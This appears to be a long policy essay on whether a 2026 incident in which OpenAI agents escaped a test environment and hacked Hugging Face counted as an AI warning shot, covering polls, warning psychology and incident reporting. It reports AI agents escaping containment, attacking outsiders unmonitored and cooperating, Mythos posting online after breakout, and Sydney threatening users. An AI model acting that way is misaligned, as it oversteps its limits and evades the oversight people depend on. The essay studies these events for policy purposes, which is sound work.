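| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
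| MONITOR Act | Would require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended harm |

Lawsuits and demands for regulation are the kind of secondary effects, or ripples, that Kasperson and colleagues described. In their account, such effects follow a change in how the public sees the risk, but the polls show little sign of one between March and September. The most likely explanation is that most voters had wanted more regulation for at least a year, and the events of the summer and autumn gave politicians a reason to act. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and in March 2026 it found that 74% did.

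Support of this kind may be less useful to a bill's sponsors than it sounds, because most voters who favour regulation are focused on other issues, while AI companies will follow every amendment. None of the proposals had become law by early December, and any that passes the new Congress will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

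## Would a serious AI incident be recognised as a warning?

OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot. Politicians reacted, but the polls hardly moved, so it is unclear how many people saw it that way. People who worry about advanced AI had argued for years about whether such an event would change anything. Governments can reasonably put off expensive precautions until a limited accident happens if one is sure to come before a catastrophe and sure to make people act. If either is doubtful, governments that wait risk being unprepared for the catastrophe.

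### The case for hope

Kahn and Forlini (2026) write in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some AI security experts used to say governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The hacking incident killed nobody but drew a quick response. On 3 August, according to the policy essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called Sam Altman in for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its data on the incident.

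People inside the industry reacted more strongly. More than 1,000 employees of leading labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. Altman said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused training afterwards. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander finds this hard to understand, because Altman had long known the arguments that something like it would happen. But Alexander also sees some cause for optimism, because if people ignore an obvious problem until it starts and then pay attention, a problem that starts small gives them a few chances to respond.

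It is hard to say how much of the response the break-in alone caused. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, told Fortune that the break-in might not lead to regulation by itself, but that Claude Mythos had alarmed American officials a few months earlier. In June President Trump had invited AI companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Several moderate shocks close together may prompt action that a single one could not.

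The AI researcher David Krueger argued in 2026 that governments can act without a disaster. He thinks people who expect politicians to wait for one are comparing AI with the wrong dangers. Politicians could usually ignore those dangers until the public forced them to act, but an AI catastrophe could kill the politicians too. Krueger expects them to treat it as seriously as a possible war once they understand this. He gives the example of nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

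Krueger also thinks the public's main problem is inattention. This fits the poll in which most voters who expected extinction left AI out of their top two issues. But the nuclear example is less encouraging than he suggests, because leaders can take a technology's danger very seriously and still race to build it. The governments that first understood the danger of an atomic bomb tried to build one before their enemies did.

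### Sitting in the smoke

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. What the students did depended on who was with them:

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

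If each of the three students had behaved as though alone, the chance of at least one of them reporting the smoke would have been:

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

Instead, five of the eight groups sat there even when the smoke made them cough. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees others who look calm for the same reason.

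Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, used this experiment to argue that people will not react to AI in time. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who would hesitate at the smoke will leave when the alarm rings. Yudkowsky explains that everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going outside. He predicted that no event would serve as an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, because people could dispute every sign of its approach, as they could with the smoke.

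A serious AI incident might not be recognised as a warning, partly because people can reinterpret each advance. Some had thought a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion, but when one beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mainly concluded that chess needed less intelligence than they had supposed. Experts do not reliably warn of advances either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI experts, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly.

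Yudkowsky was writing about signs that AGI is near. An accident is different because it has a date and a victim, and in July the company responsible admitted what had happened. The letter from lab employees may also have worked a little like an alarm, because it showed each signer that a thousand colleagues were worried too. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, thinks its main purpose was to create this shared knowledge among the American companies. That knowledge did not reach the whole of society, but the letter still makes Yudkowsky's unqualified prediction that no such moment will come look too strong.

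Katja Grace (2021) doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks alarms mostly help by waking people up or alerting those who have not seen the fire. In schools and offices, they also work because someone in authority has already decided that everyone must leave when the bell rings. People have to set up alarms of that kind, so the lack of one for AI may only mean that nobody has done so.

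In Grace's view, societies usually respond to danger without any single alarm. A few people become worried and look for evidence, and others gradually join them. This happened with damage to the ozone layer. In 1976 a report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported the scientists who had raised the problem, and several countries then banned some uses of the chemicals responsible. Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes this process too slow, but not that it prevents people from acting.

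Her account fits the growth of concern about AI since 2017 better than Yudkowsky's does, but it is less reassuring about timing. Scientists published the ozone theory in 1974, and governments signed the main treaty in 1987. Whether thirteen years would be fast enough for AI depends on how quickly the danger grows, which people disagree about.

### A conclusion, not a fact

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the essayist Gwern Branwen points out that nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, because otherwise people would call it a disaster, so sceptics can always say the event was harmless. Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and complains that people who promise to worry about AI after a warning shot are only promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them.

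Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023. Sydney threatened some users but had no means of carrying out the threats, so many people found them funny, and Microsoft adjusted the software. He thinks an early attempt by an AI to deceive or manipulate people will usually look like this, because a system too weak to succeed will also look clumsy.

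Near misses can reassure people, as the hurricane experiments found. When they keep happening inside an organisation, they can also change its standards, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. She developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in its booster rockets at all. Engineers found damage after some early flights, but the shuttles had returned safely, so the engineers decided a little damage was acceptable. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the new standard instead of the original one, so no single decision looked reckless to them.

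Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an anonymous employee said that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. Models had escaped from test environments before, and staff tried to patch the hole each time. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's own technical report later showed that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. This suggests normalisation but doesn't establish it, because careful engineers also patch flaws. Patching becomes normalisation when staff stop asking why escapes keep happening, or come to regard them as an ordinary part of testing.

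How much should a mild incident reassure anyone? Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort from the limited harm in July, and compares this to deciding that a hurricane is nothing to fear because its first cloud brought only light rain. Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that AI agents would ever attack outsiders without instructions, and that one such attack in ten would be disastrous, judging by ten comparable hacks by people. Then the first attack happens, and is mild. If more attacks will follow, the risk that the next one happens and is disastrous changes as follows:

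before: 0.2 × 1/10 = 2%

after: 1 × 1/11 ≈ 9%

The mild outcome slightly lowers the estimate of how bad attacks are, but the attack itself removes any doubt that they will happen. For someone who was already certain that attacks would happen, the risk falls from 10% to 9%. The incident should therefore slightly reassure that person and alarm someone who had doubted they would happen, and both reactions are rational.

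Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and know what to do next. In her imaginary example, an AI that runs intensive care equipment kills several thousand patients because it has decided that this would minimise suffering. The first hospital blames a power cut, the second blames a faulty update, and one family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest.

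Elmore says her reaction to ChatGPT shows how preparation helps. She already had views about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation, so when she saw one do it, she left her job and started campaigning. Her account describes well how people come to act on a warning, but it does not show that they interpret it correctly. Someone who has learned in advance that a certain event would prove AI is dangerous will treat the event as proof when it happens, even if it has an innocent explanation. Preparation is safer if people also decide in advance what would count as evidence against the danger.

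### Eight criteria for a warning shot

In 2026 researchers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an immediate halt to the development of more powerful AI, proposed eight criteria for a successful warning shot. They applied them to hypothetical events such as a pandemic started with AI's help, and concluded that there may never be a warning that leads to an adequate response. The July break-in allows a test on a real case:

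| Criterion | What it requires | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event can be expected to happen | Met, since it happened |
| Timely | There is still time to prevent something worse | Unknown |
| Visceral | People feel its importance | Met for some insiders, doubtful for the public |
| Sudden | It comes as a distinct moment | Mostly met |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need to change their minds | Met for many officials, but not for many AI researchers |
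| Attributed to AI | People see AI as a cause | Mostly met |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Mixed |
| Response available | A suitable policy is ready, and so are people to promote it | Partly met |

Several of these verdicts could reasonably go the other way. The MIRI researchers compare two earlier cyberattacks to judge what counts as visceral. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which took technical skill but had little lasting effect on people outside the security world. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, shut its pipeline because of an attack on its billing systems, and drivers queued for petrol. People seem to respond more to disruption in their own lives than to a hacker's skill. By that standard the July break-in was a weak signal, because few people outside the two companies would have noticed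 it without being told.

Judging whether a warning is timely requires taking a position on how soon AI could become uncontrollable. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators who studied the agents' behaviour calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Someone who expects AI progress to slow would say there is plenty of time for more warnings.

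The requirement of surprise is hard to reconcile with Elmore's advice. People need to know enough to understand the event, but if they expect it too confidently, it won't give them a reason to change their minds. An event might be most persuasive to someone who had heard the warning and thought it far-fetched, as many officials probably had.

The backlash criterion depends on what MIRI wants. Its researchers count a warning as successful if it leads people to restrain AI development, so they would rate poorly a government response that protected hospitals and power stations against hackers. A person who thinks AI can be made safe might call that the right response. A more neutral criterion would be whether the response matches what the incident revealed.

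They left the last criterion out of their grading because it depends more on preparation than on the event. In July some policies were close to ready. Members of Congress already had proposals for safety reports and audits, and a revised bill appeared within days, although Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cautions that it may be too soon to credit the break-in. An international agreement to slow AI was much further off, since it would need negotiations with China and a way to check that both sides were complying.

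A long list of criteria also makes success look unlikely almost regardless of the event. If each of the eight had an 80% chance of being met, independently of the rest, the chance of meeting them all would be:

0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

But the criteria are not independent, since a sudden event is more likely to be visceral. A strong result on one may also make up for a weak result on another. The list is more useful for explaining why a warning failed than for predicting whether one will fail.

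### How people could react too weakly

People can get used to a danger if it grows in small steps. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several incidents that came before July and attracted much less attention. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its model Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful hacks. Over the following months, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without being instructed to.

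The essay suggests that the July break-in drew attention partly because OpenAI announced it and presented it as important, while Anthropic had described the Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page document. If that is right, AI companies are the first amplification station for news of their own accidents, and they can weaken the signal by placing it where few people will read it. They may also be able to withhold the news entirely. Booth reports that the laws in California and New York require a company to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the July break-in.

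Later information can revive fading public attention to an incident. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their 91-page investigation in late August, and the story "roared back to life", as Platformer put it. Many readers were alarmed by how many agents took part and how they had cooperated, which the original announcement had left out.

People can also misplace the blame. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, describes three common ways of dismissing the break-in. Some people called it a marketing stunt. Others said that software has no intentions, or that the models were only imitating hacker stories in their training data. The first claim is hard to believe, since OpenAI had to admit to hacking a partner and says it stopped training as a result. The other two could be true, but Hugging Face would have lost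 the same data either way.

Other critics blame OpenAI more than its models. The researcher Johannes Klingebiel complains in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that saying the AI "went rogue" shifts responsibility away from the company. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* stresses that the operators did not monitor their agents well enough. Both points are fair, and neither is an underreaction. But it would be a mistake to conclude that, because OpenAI was careless, we can learn nothing from what the agents did when nobody was watching.

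The third danger is that people treat a small repair as if it solved the whole problem. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, contrasts AI companies with aviation, where investigators trace each crash to its causes. It argues that when an AI misbehaves, the company retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the AI caused it. The METR and Redwood investigation was a step towards aviation's approach, but it lasted six days, and OpenAI allowed it voluntarily.

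The book's companion also uses COVID-19 to show that even a disaster may not lead to an obvious precaution. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. The companion argues that the mere possibility should have been enough to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, yet most of that research was continuing in August 2025. Some virologists would answer that the research helps them prepare for natural outbreaks, so not everyone would count its continuation as an underreaction. The case still shows that uncertainty about a cause can delay action for years.

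### How people could react too strongly

A shock can give people an excuse to do something they already wanted to do. The companion's example is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though Iraq had little to do with them. It suggests that politicians might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. The invasion is an odd precedent to find encouraging, because it is one of the best-known examples of a response aimed at the wrong target.

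After July, open models, which anyone can download and run, were the most likely wrong target for restrictions. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Fortune that he expected governments to restrict open models with advanced hacking skills. The case for doing so is reasonable, since nobody can withdraw an open model once criminals have it. But the models that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI and ran on its computers, so a ban on open models would not have prevented the attack.

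The safeguards that officials and companies tightened after Mythos might have made the attack harder to investigate. Hugging Face, the victim, said that safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help analysing the break-in because they could not distinguish studying an attack from preparing one. It used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead. Export controls caused wider disruption in June, when they forced Anthropic to switch off Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable, for everyone. The government lifted them two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards. Losing a model for two weeks may be justified if it closes a dangerous gap, but a permanent rule of the same kind would do far more harm.

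Fear of AI attacks can also start a race to build AI for defence. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, the chip company Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, asked for $100 million to build cyber defences. Both companies would gain from wider use of open models. Alexander thinks supporters exaggerated what GLM-5.2 had done. It had read through the records after the attackers had taken what they wanted, rather than fighting them off.

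Better defences are worth building, and defenders may need capable AI to build them. But attackers can also use a model that is good at finding flaws. If companies respond to an escaped model by rushing to build stronger ones, they could spend heavily on protection and still leave their own test environments insecure.

### How to tell which way things are going

How people treat particular incidents and rules is a better guide than the amount of alarm, because a government can overreact and underreact at the same time, for example by banning open models while leaving laboratory tests unsupervised.

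Habituation should be visible when two similar incidents happen some months apart. There are already some cases to compare, since Anthropic found three earlier ones after reviewing its records in the summer and Meta disclosed another on 6 August. If officials and companies investigate a later incident less thoroughly, although it was just as serious and nobody has found a reason to think such incidents are safe, they have probably grown used to them. Less coverage of the later incident would be weak evidence, because people learn less from a repeated event than from the first.

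Written limits help to detect the normalisation of deviance, because people can check whether a company keeps to them. OpenAI's safety policy says that it will halt further development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer thought the July attack appeared to meet that definition, but OpenAI did not reply when asked. A company that breaks its own limit is behaving as the shuttle engineers did if it then relaxes the limit without new evidence that this is safe, but not if it stops, finds the cause and publishes it.

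According to Booth's source, OpenAI closely monitored the agents that its staff used for coding, but did not by default monitor models under evaluation. Fixing only the flaw that the escaped agents exploited would still leave those models unmonitored by default. If another model escapes through a different flaw and again goes unnoticed for days, we will know that the repair was too narrow.

One way to test a proposed restriction is to ask whether it would have prevented or shortened the July break-in. Requiring companies to isolate and monitor dangerous tests probably would have. A rule that would have done neither may still be justified by some other danger, but its supporters should say which one. For defensive AI, the most useful figures would be how quickly organisations fix the flaws that new tools find, and how much of the money AI companies spend on containing their models rather than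 making them more capable.

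## What helps people judge warnings better?

Warnings would be easier to judge if people knew how likely the danger was, why earlier alarms had failed and what had happened in past incidents. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, mostly with weather forecasts, because forecasters soon learn whether a warning was right. Experiments on AI have mostly measured whether people changed their minds, which doesn't show whether their judgment improved.

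### Giving the probability

For *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had 354 psychology students run an imaginary road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a forecast temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 salting the roads. They paid a $5,000 penalty if unsalted roads froze. Salting is worthwhile under the cost-loss rule when the chance of freezing is above 20%.

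Most students also received advice from a computer program, which recommended salt at a different threshold for each group. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 nights, so a student who always followed the advice would have had these results:

| Program advises salt when the chance of freezing is at least | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 warnings | 0 | $56,000 |
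| 20% | 29 of 45 warnings | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 warnings | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 warnings | 11 | $70,000 |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the advice worse, because the extra missed freezes cost more than the salt saved. It could still help if people trusted the rarer warnings more. The alternative was to keep the threshold at 20% and show students the probability of freezing next to the advice.

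Showing students the probability helped more than raising the threshold. With the 20% threshold and no probability, their choices had an expected cost of about $1,050 a night, compared with $920 for the best possible choices. Adding the probability reduced the cost to $991, removing about 45% of the avoidable loss. Raising the threshold to 30% instead reduced it only to $1,033, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Students who saw the probability also followed the advice more.

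The comparison somewhat favours probabilities because the higher threshold lowered the false-alarm ratio only from 64% to 60%. The cry-wolf effect was moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). It showed up mainly in the group with the most false alarms.

A person who hears "30%" and then sees no ice has little reason to think the forecaster was wrong. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which used a similar game, supports this explanation. Simply recommending a precaution worked less well than giving a probability, because the recommendation's false certainty made it more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Combining the two captured most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the forecaster turned probabilities into recommendations was no substitute for giving the numbers.

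But giving people probabilities can lead to worse decisions when the danger is rare and extreme. In another version of the salting game, by the same researchers, students faced a chance of a freeze so severe that only a more expensive salt would work. The expensive salt was worth buying if the chance was at least 17%. When it was 31%, only 29% of students who saw the probability bought the salt, compared with 83% of those who saw just the forecast temperature. Among students told how many times likelier the freeze was than on a typical winter night, 91% bought it. But 41% of students given that kind of forecast also bought it when the chance was only 10%, too low to justify the price. Each group had only about two dozen students.

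People who hear that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe may take it to mean "probably not" and stop listening. Giving the 5% along with a specific precaution and its cost may help them judge whether the precaution is worth taking at those odds. Comparing the risk with that of a typical year would not help, because nobody knows the typical rate of AI catastrophes.

### What better tornado warnings might be worth

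The US National Weather Service plans to add probabilities to tornado warnings. Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, estimated that this would benefit American households by $76 million to $139 million a year, on top of the $96 million to $140 million that existing warnings provide. The forecasts would be no more accurate, but people would know more about what forecasters already think, so those who find sheltering especially inconvenient could wait for a higher probability before sheltering.

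Ugarov asked about 1,100 people what they would do at different probabilities, then combined their answers with data on deaths, injuries and the value of time spent sheltering. In the mail survey, 60% said they would act at a 20% chance of a tornado within ten miles. An ordinary warning implies a chance of about 35%, so many people would apparently like to hear about less likely tornadoes too. With a life valued at $11.1 million, the total benefit is equivalent to saving 7 to 12 lives a year.

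These figures depend on what people say they would do. Ugarov also assumes that people who first look for more information will still take shelter before a tornado arrives. If some wait too long, the benefit will be smaller. The estimate is a reasonable argument for trying probabilistic warnings, but it cannot replace a count of casualties after the warnings have been used.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

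British ministers overstated the safety of beef partly because they feared how people would react to uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether such fears are justified. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure for unemployment, global warming or the number of tigers in India. Average trust in the figure was 4.52 when it appeared alone and 4.31 when it appeared with a range, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust fell to 3.51 when people read only that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. In later experiments, including one with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, numerical ranges also reduced trust only slightly.

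These figures described the past or present, and their ranges were fairly narrow (about 5% either side of the estimate for unemployment). *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* extended the comparison to statements about the future, and found that expressing uncertainty in words again made figures seem more uncertain than expressing it in numbers, although the difference was smaller. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can differ tenfold. People might trust a forecaster less after seeing a range that wide, possibly with good reason.

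### Explaining a false alarm

False alarms can do much less damage when people can see a likely reason for them. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 people in a driving simulator, most of them with a collision alarm. Two groups had equally unreliable systems, in which 12 of the 17 alarms were unnecessary. One group's unnecessary alarms sounded when something visible was happening, such as a vehicle parking, while the other's sounded at random. The first group rated their trust in the system at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the second, and were also more likely to brake when a real danger came.

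The two groups had the same false-alarm ratio, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Similarly, many of the people who spoke to Trainor and colleagues about tornadoes distinguished reasonable warnings from those without good cause. But each group in the simulator had only 16 drivers, and they could see the cause of the alarms for themselves without anyone explaining it.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* tested the effect of explaining why a computer aid might make mistakes. Participants used the aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might err. The explanation made people trust the aid and rely on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

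Both good and bad forecasters can therefore keep followers by explaining their failed predictions. Someone whose predictions about AI keep failing could do so by always having a plausible reason. Listeners need a way to check that reason, such as a test result that prompted the original warning or a record of what the forecaster predicted.

Evidence from real emergencies is weaker. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie advises agencies to tell the public why an alarm was false and says that people will then usually respond to the next one, but does not test this. In October 2024, a planned military explosion triggered Israel's earthquake warning system, which alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*,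 surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards and found that most were still willing to follow such alerts. The survey compared people who had received the alert with people who had not, so it cannot isolate the effect of knowing what caused the alert.

### Talking about AI risk

Critics such as Philip Ball worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Each participant read five news headlines about AI threatening humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none.

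In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than a catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, ratings of the impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a possible distraction effect, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

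This is good evidence that a person can worry about both kinds of harm. But in a questionnaire that asks about each one, the two don't have to compete for attention the way they do on a front page or in a legislature's timetable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, notes that the findings do not establish what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

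Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about harms close to people's lives. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, who found messages about extinction more compelling than most groups did, the theme ranked fourth.

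The test ranks messages only against one another, and respondents did not have to sign a petition or contact a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate extinction to their own experience. The test also cannot rule out that respondents thought extinction unlikely. Even if concrete messages do mobilise people, they may not produce the policies campaigners want. Americans who voted against data centres acted on a concrete concern, but restricting the centres' water use does little to keep AI under human control.

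A public talk gives people more time to consider an argument than a headline does. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after. These people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies developed it largely without outside interference. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

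Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven wide ranges, so the median can jump when only a few of them move to a different range.

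The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 attendees. The study had no control group, and the speaker helped write it. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. More importantly, nobody knows whether their judgment improved. The talk moved the audience closer to the true probability if that is 90%, but further from it if it is 5%. People also became more confident, but a persuasive talk could have that effect whether it was right or wrong.

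### Making warnings easier to check

Other proposals would change what experts and companies publish, so that people had something better to judge:

| Proposal | Evidence from other fields | What still rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| State a probability | Experiments with weather forecasts | That it helps with extreme dangers that have no track record |
| State a date and what would count against the warning | Little direct evidence | That people would remember these details and use them |
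| Score past forecasts | Weather forecasting and forecasting contests | That the public would use the scores, and that skill on near-term questions carries over to catastrophes |
| Require companies to report incidents | Long use in aviation and nuclear power | That reports would improve public judgment as well as safety |
| Investigate incidents independently | Long use in aviation | The same |

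A checkable warning might read: "There is a 60% chance that another AI agent will attack an outside organisation without instructions by the end of 2027. If none does, I will halve my estimate of the risk for 2028." The stated probability also lets listeners work out how much trust the forecaster should lose if no attack happens. Few people give warnings like this, because vague ones are harder to prove wrong. Details also get lost in retelling, as in the triclosan experiment, but a permanent public record would at least let people look up the original wording.

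Such a record would also let people score the forecasts in it. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 5% scores 0.05², or 0.0025, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

Scores can soon expose a forecaster who is wildly wrong, but small differences on rare events take much longer to detect. Suppose that events of some kind really happen 10% of the time, and one forecaster always says 10% while another always says 5%. The better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.0025 a question, and the standard deviation of that advantage is 0.03. For the average advantage to be twice its standard error, the number of independent questions has to be about:

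(2 × 0.03 / 0.0025)² = 576

Scoring forecasts against outcomes could help identify people who consistently exaggerate or dismiss the dangers of AI, but it will not soon settle whether the chance of a major disaster is 5% or 10%. Forecasts of extinction can't be usefully scored. The public may ignore the scores, since people in tornado-prone areas had little idea how often their local warnings were false. Journalists could help by printing a forecaster's track record next to each new prediction.

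Incident reports would give forecasters and the public more evidence for judging warnings. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026).

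Both laws set a high bar for what counts as an incident, so they won't require companies to report many of the near misses that could reveal a danger early. OpenAI, for example, had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Companies may also be slow to report against their own interests, as some governments were after Y2K. A lower bar would catch more near misses, but it could also make them harder to find among ordinary software faults. If reports doubled, readers would need to know whether AI had become more dangerous, companies were running more of it, or staff had become better at noticing problems.

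Independent investigators can report what a company leaves out. The METR and Redwood Research report on the July break-in shows that outsiders can find important facts in a few days, but they needed OpenAI's permission. Investigators who may want access again have a reason to soften their criticism, so a legal right of access would make their findings easier to trust.

Aviation's record is evidence that independent investigations help prevent accidents, although better aircraft and training also made flying safer. It is less certain whether investigations also help the public judge the danger, and the polls after METR's report showed no large change in beliefs about AI.

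### Who decides what counts as better judgment?

People who try to improve public judgment may target the judgments they disagree with. Trippenbach and colleagues openly want public pressure for rules against AI's risks, including catastrophic ones. They acknowledge that the availability heuristic can make a tragedy such as a teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot seem more common than it is. Yet they recommend using vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". This may be effective campaigning, but it exploits a bias instead of correcting it. AI companies can also favor their own side by treating fear of their products as ignorance and offering to educate people out of it.

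Campaigners and companies are entitled to persuade people, provided they don't present persuasion as neutral help. The best reply to the objection is that some remedies improve decisions without favouring alarm or reassurance. On ordinary nights in the second salting game, students who saw probabilities bought salt on 8% of the nights when it was not worth buying, compared with 17% for students who saw only a temperature. Both groups bought it about equally often when it was worth buying, so the probabilities had helped students tell the two kinds of night apart.

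Researchers could test remedies for biased judgment about AI by collecting old AI warnings, some of which came true and some of which did not, disguising them so that nobody recognises the outcome, and asking people how much they believe each one. If a remedy works, people who receive it should believe the true warnings more and the false ones less. If they believe all the warnings more, or all of them less, the remedy has only changed how trusting they are, without helping them tell true warnings from false ones.

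Whoever chooses the warnings could still favour one side, though having sceptics and worried experts choose them together would make that harder. A larger problem is that the test can include only warnings whose outcomes are known, so people might learn to judge predictions about jobs or deepfakes well but still judge predictions of extinction badly.
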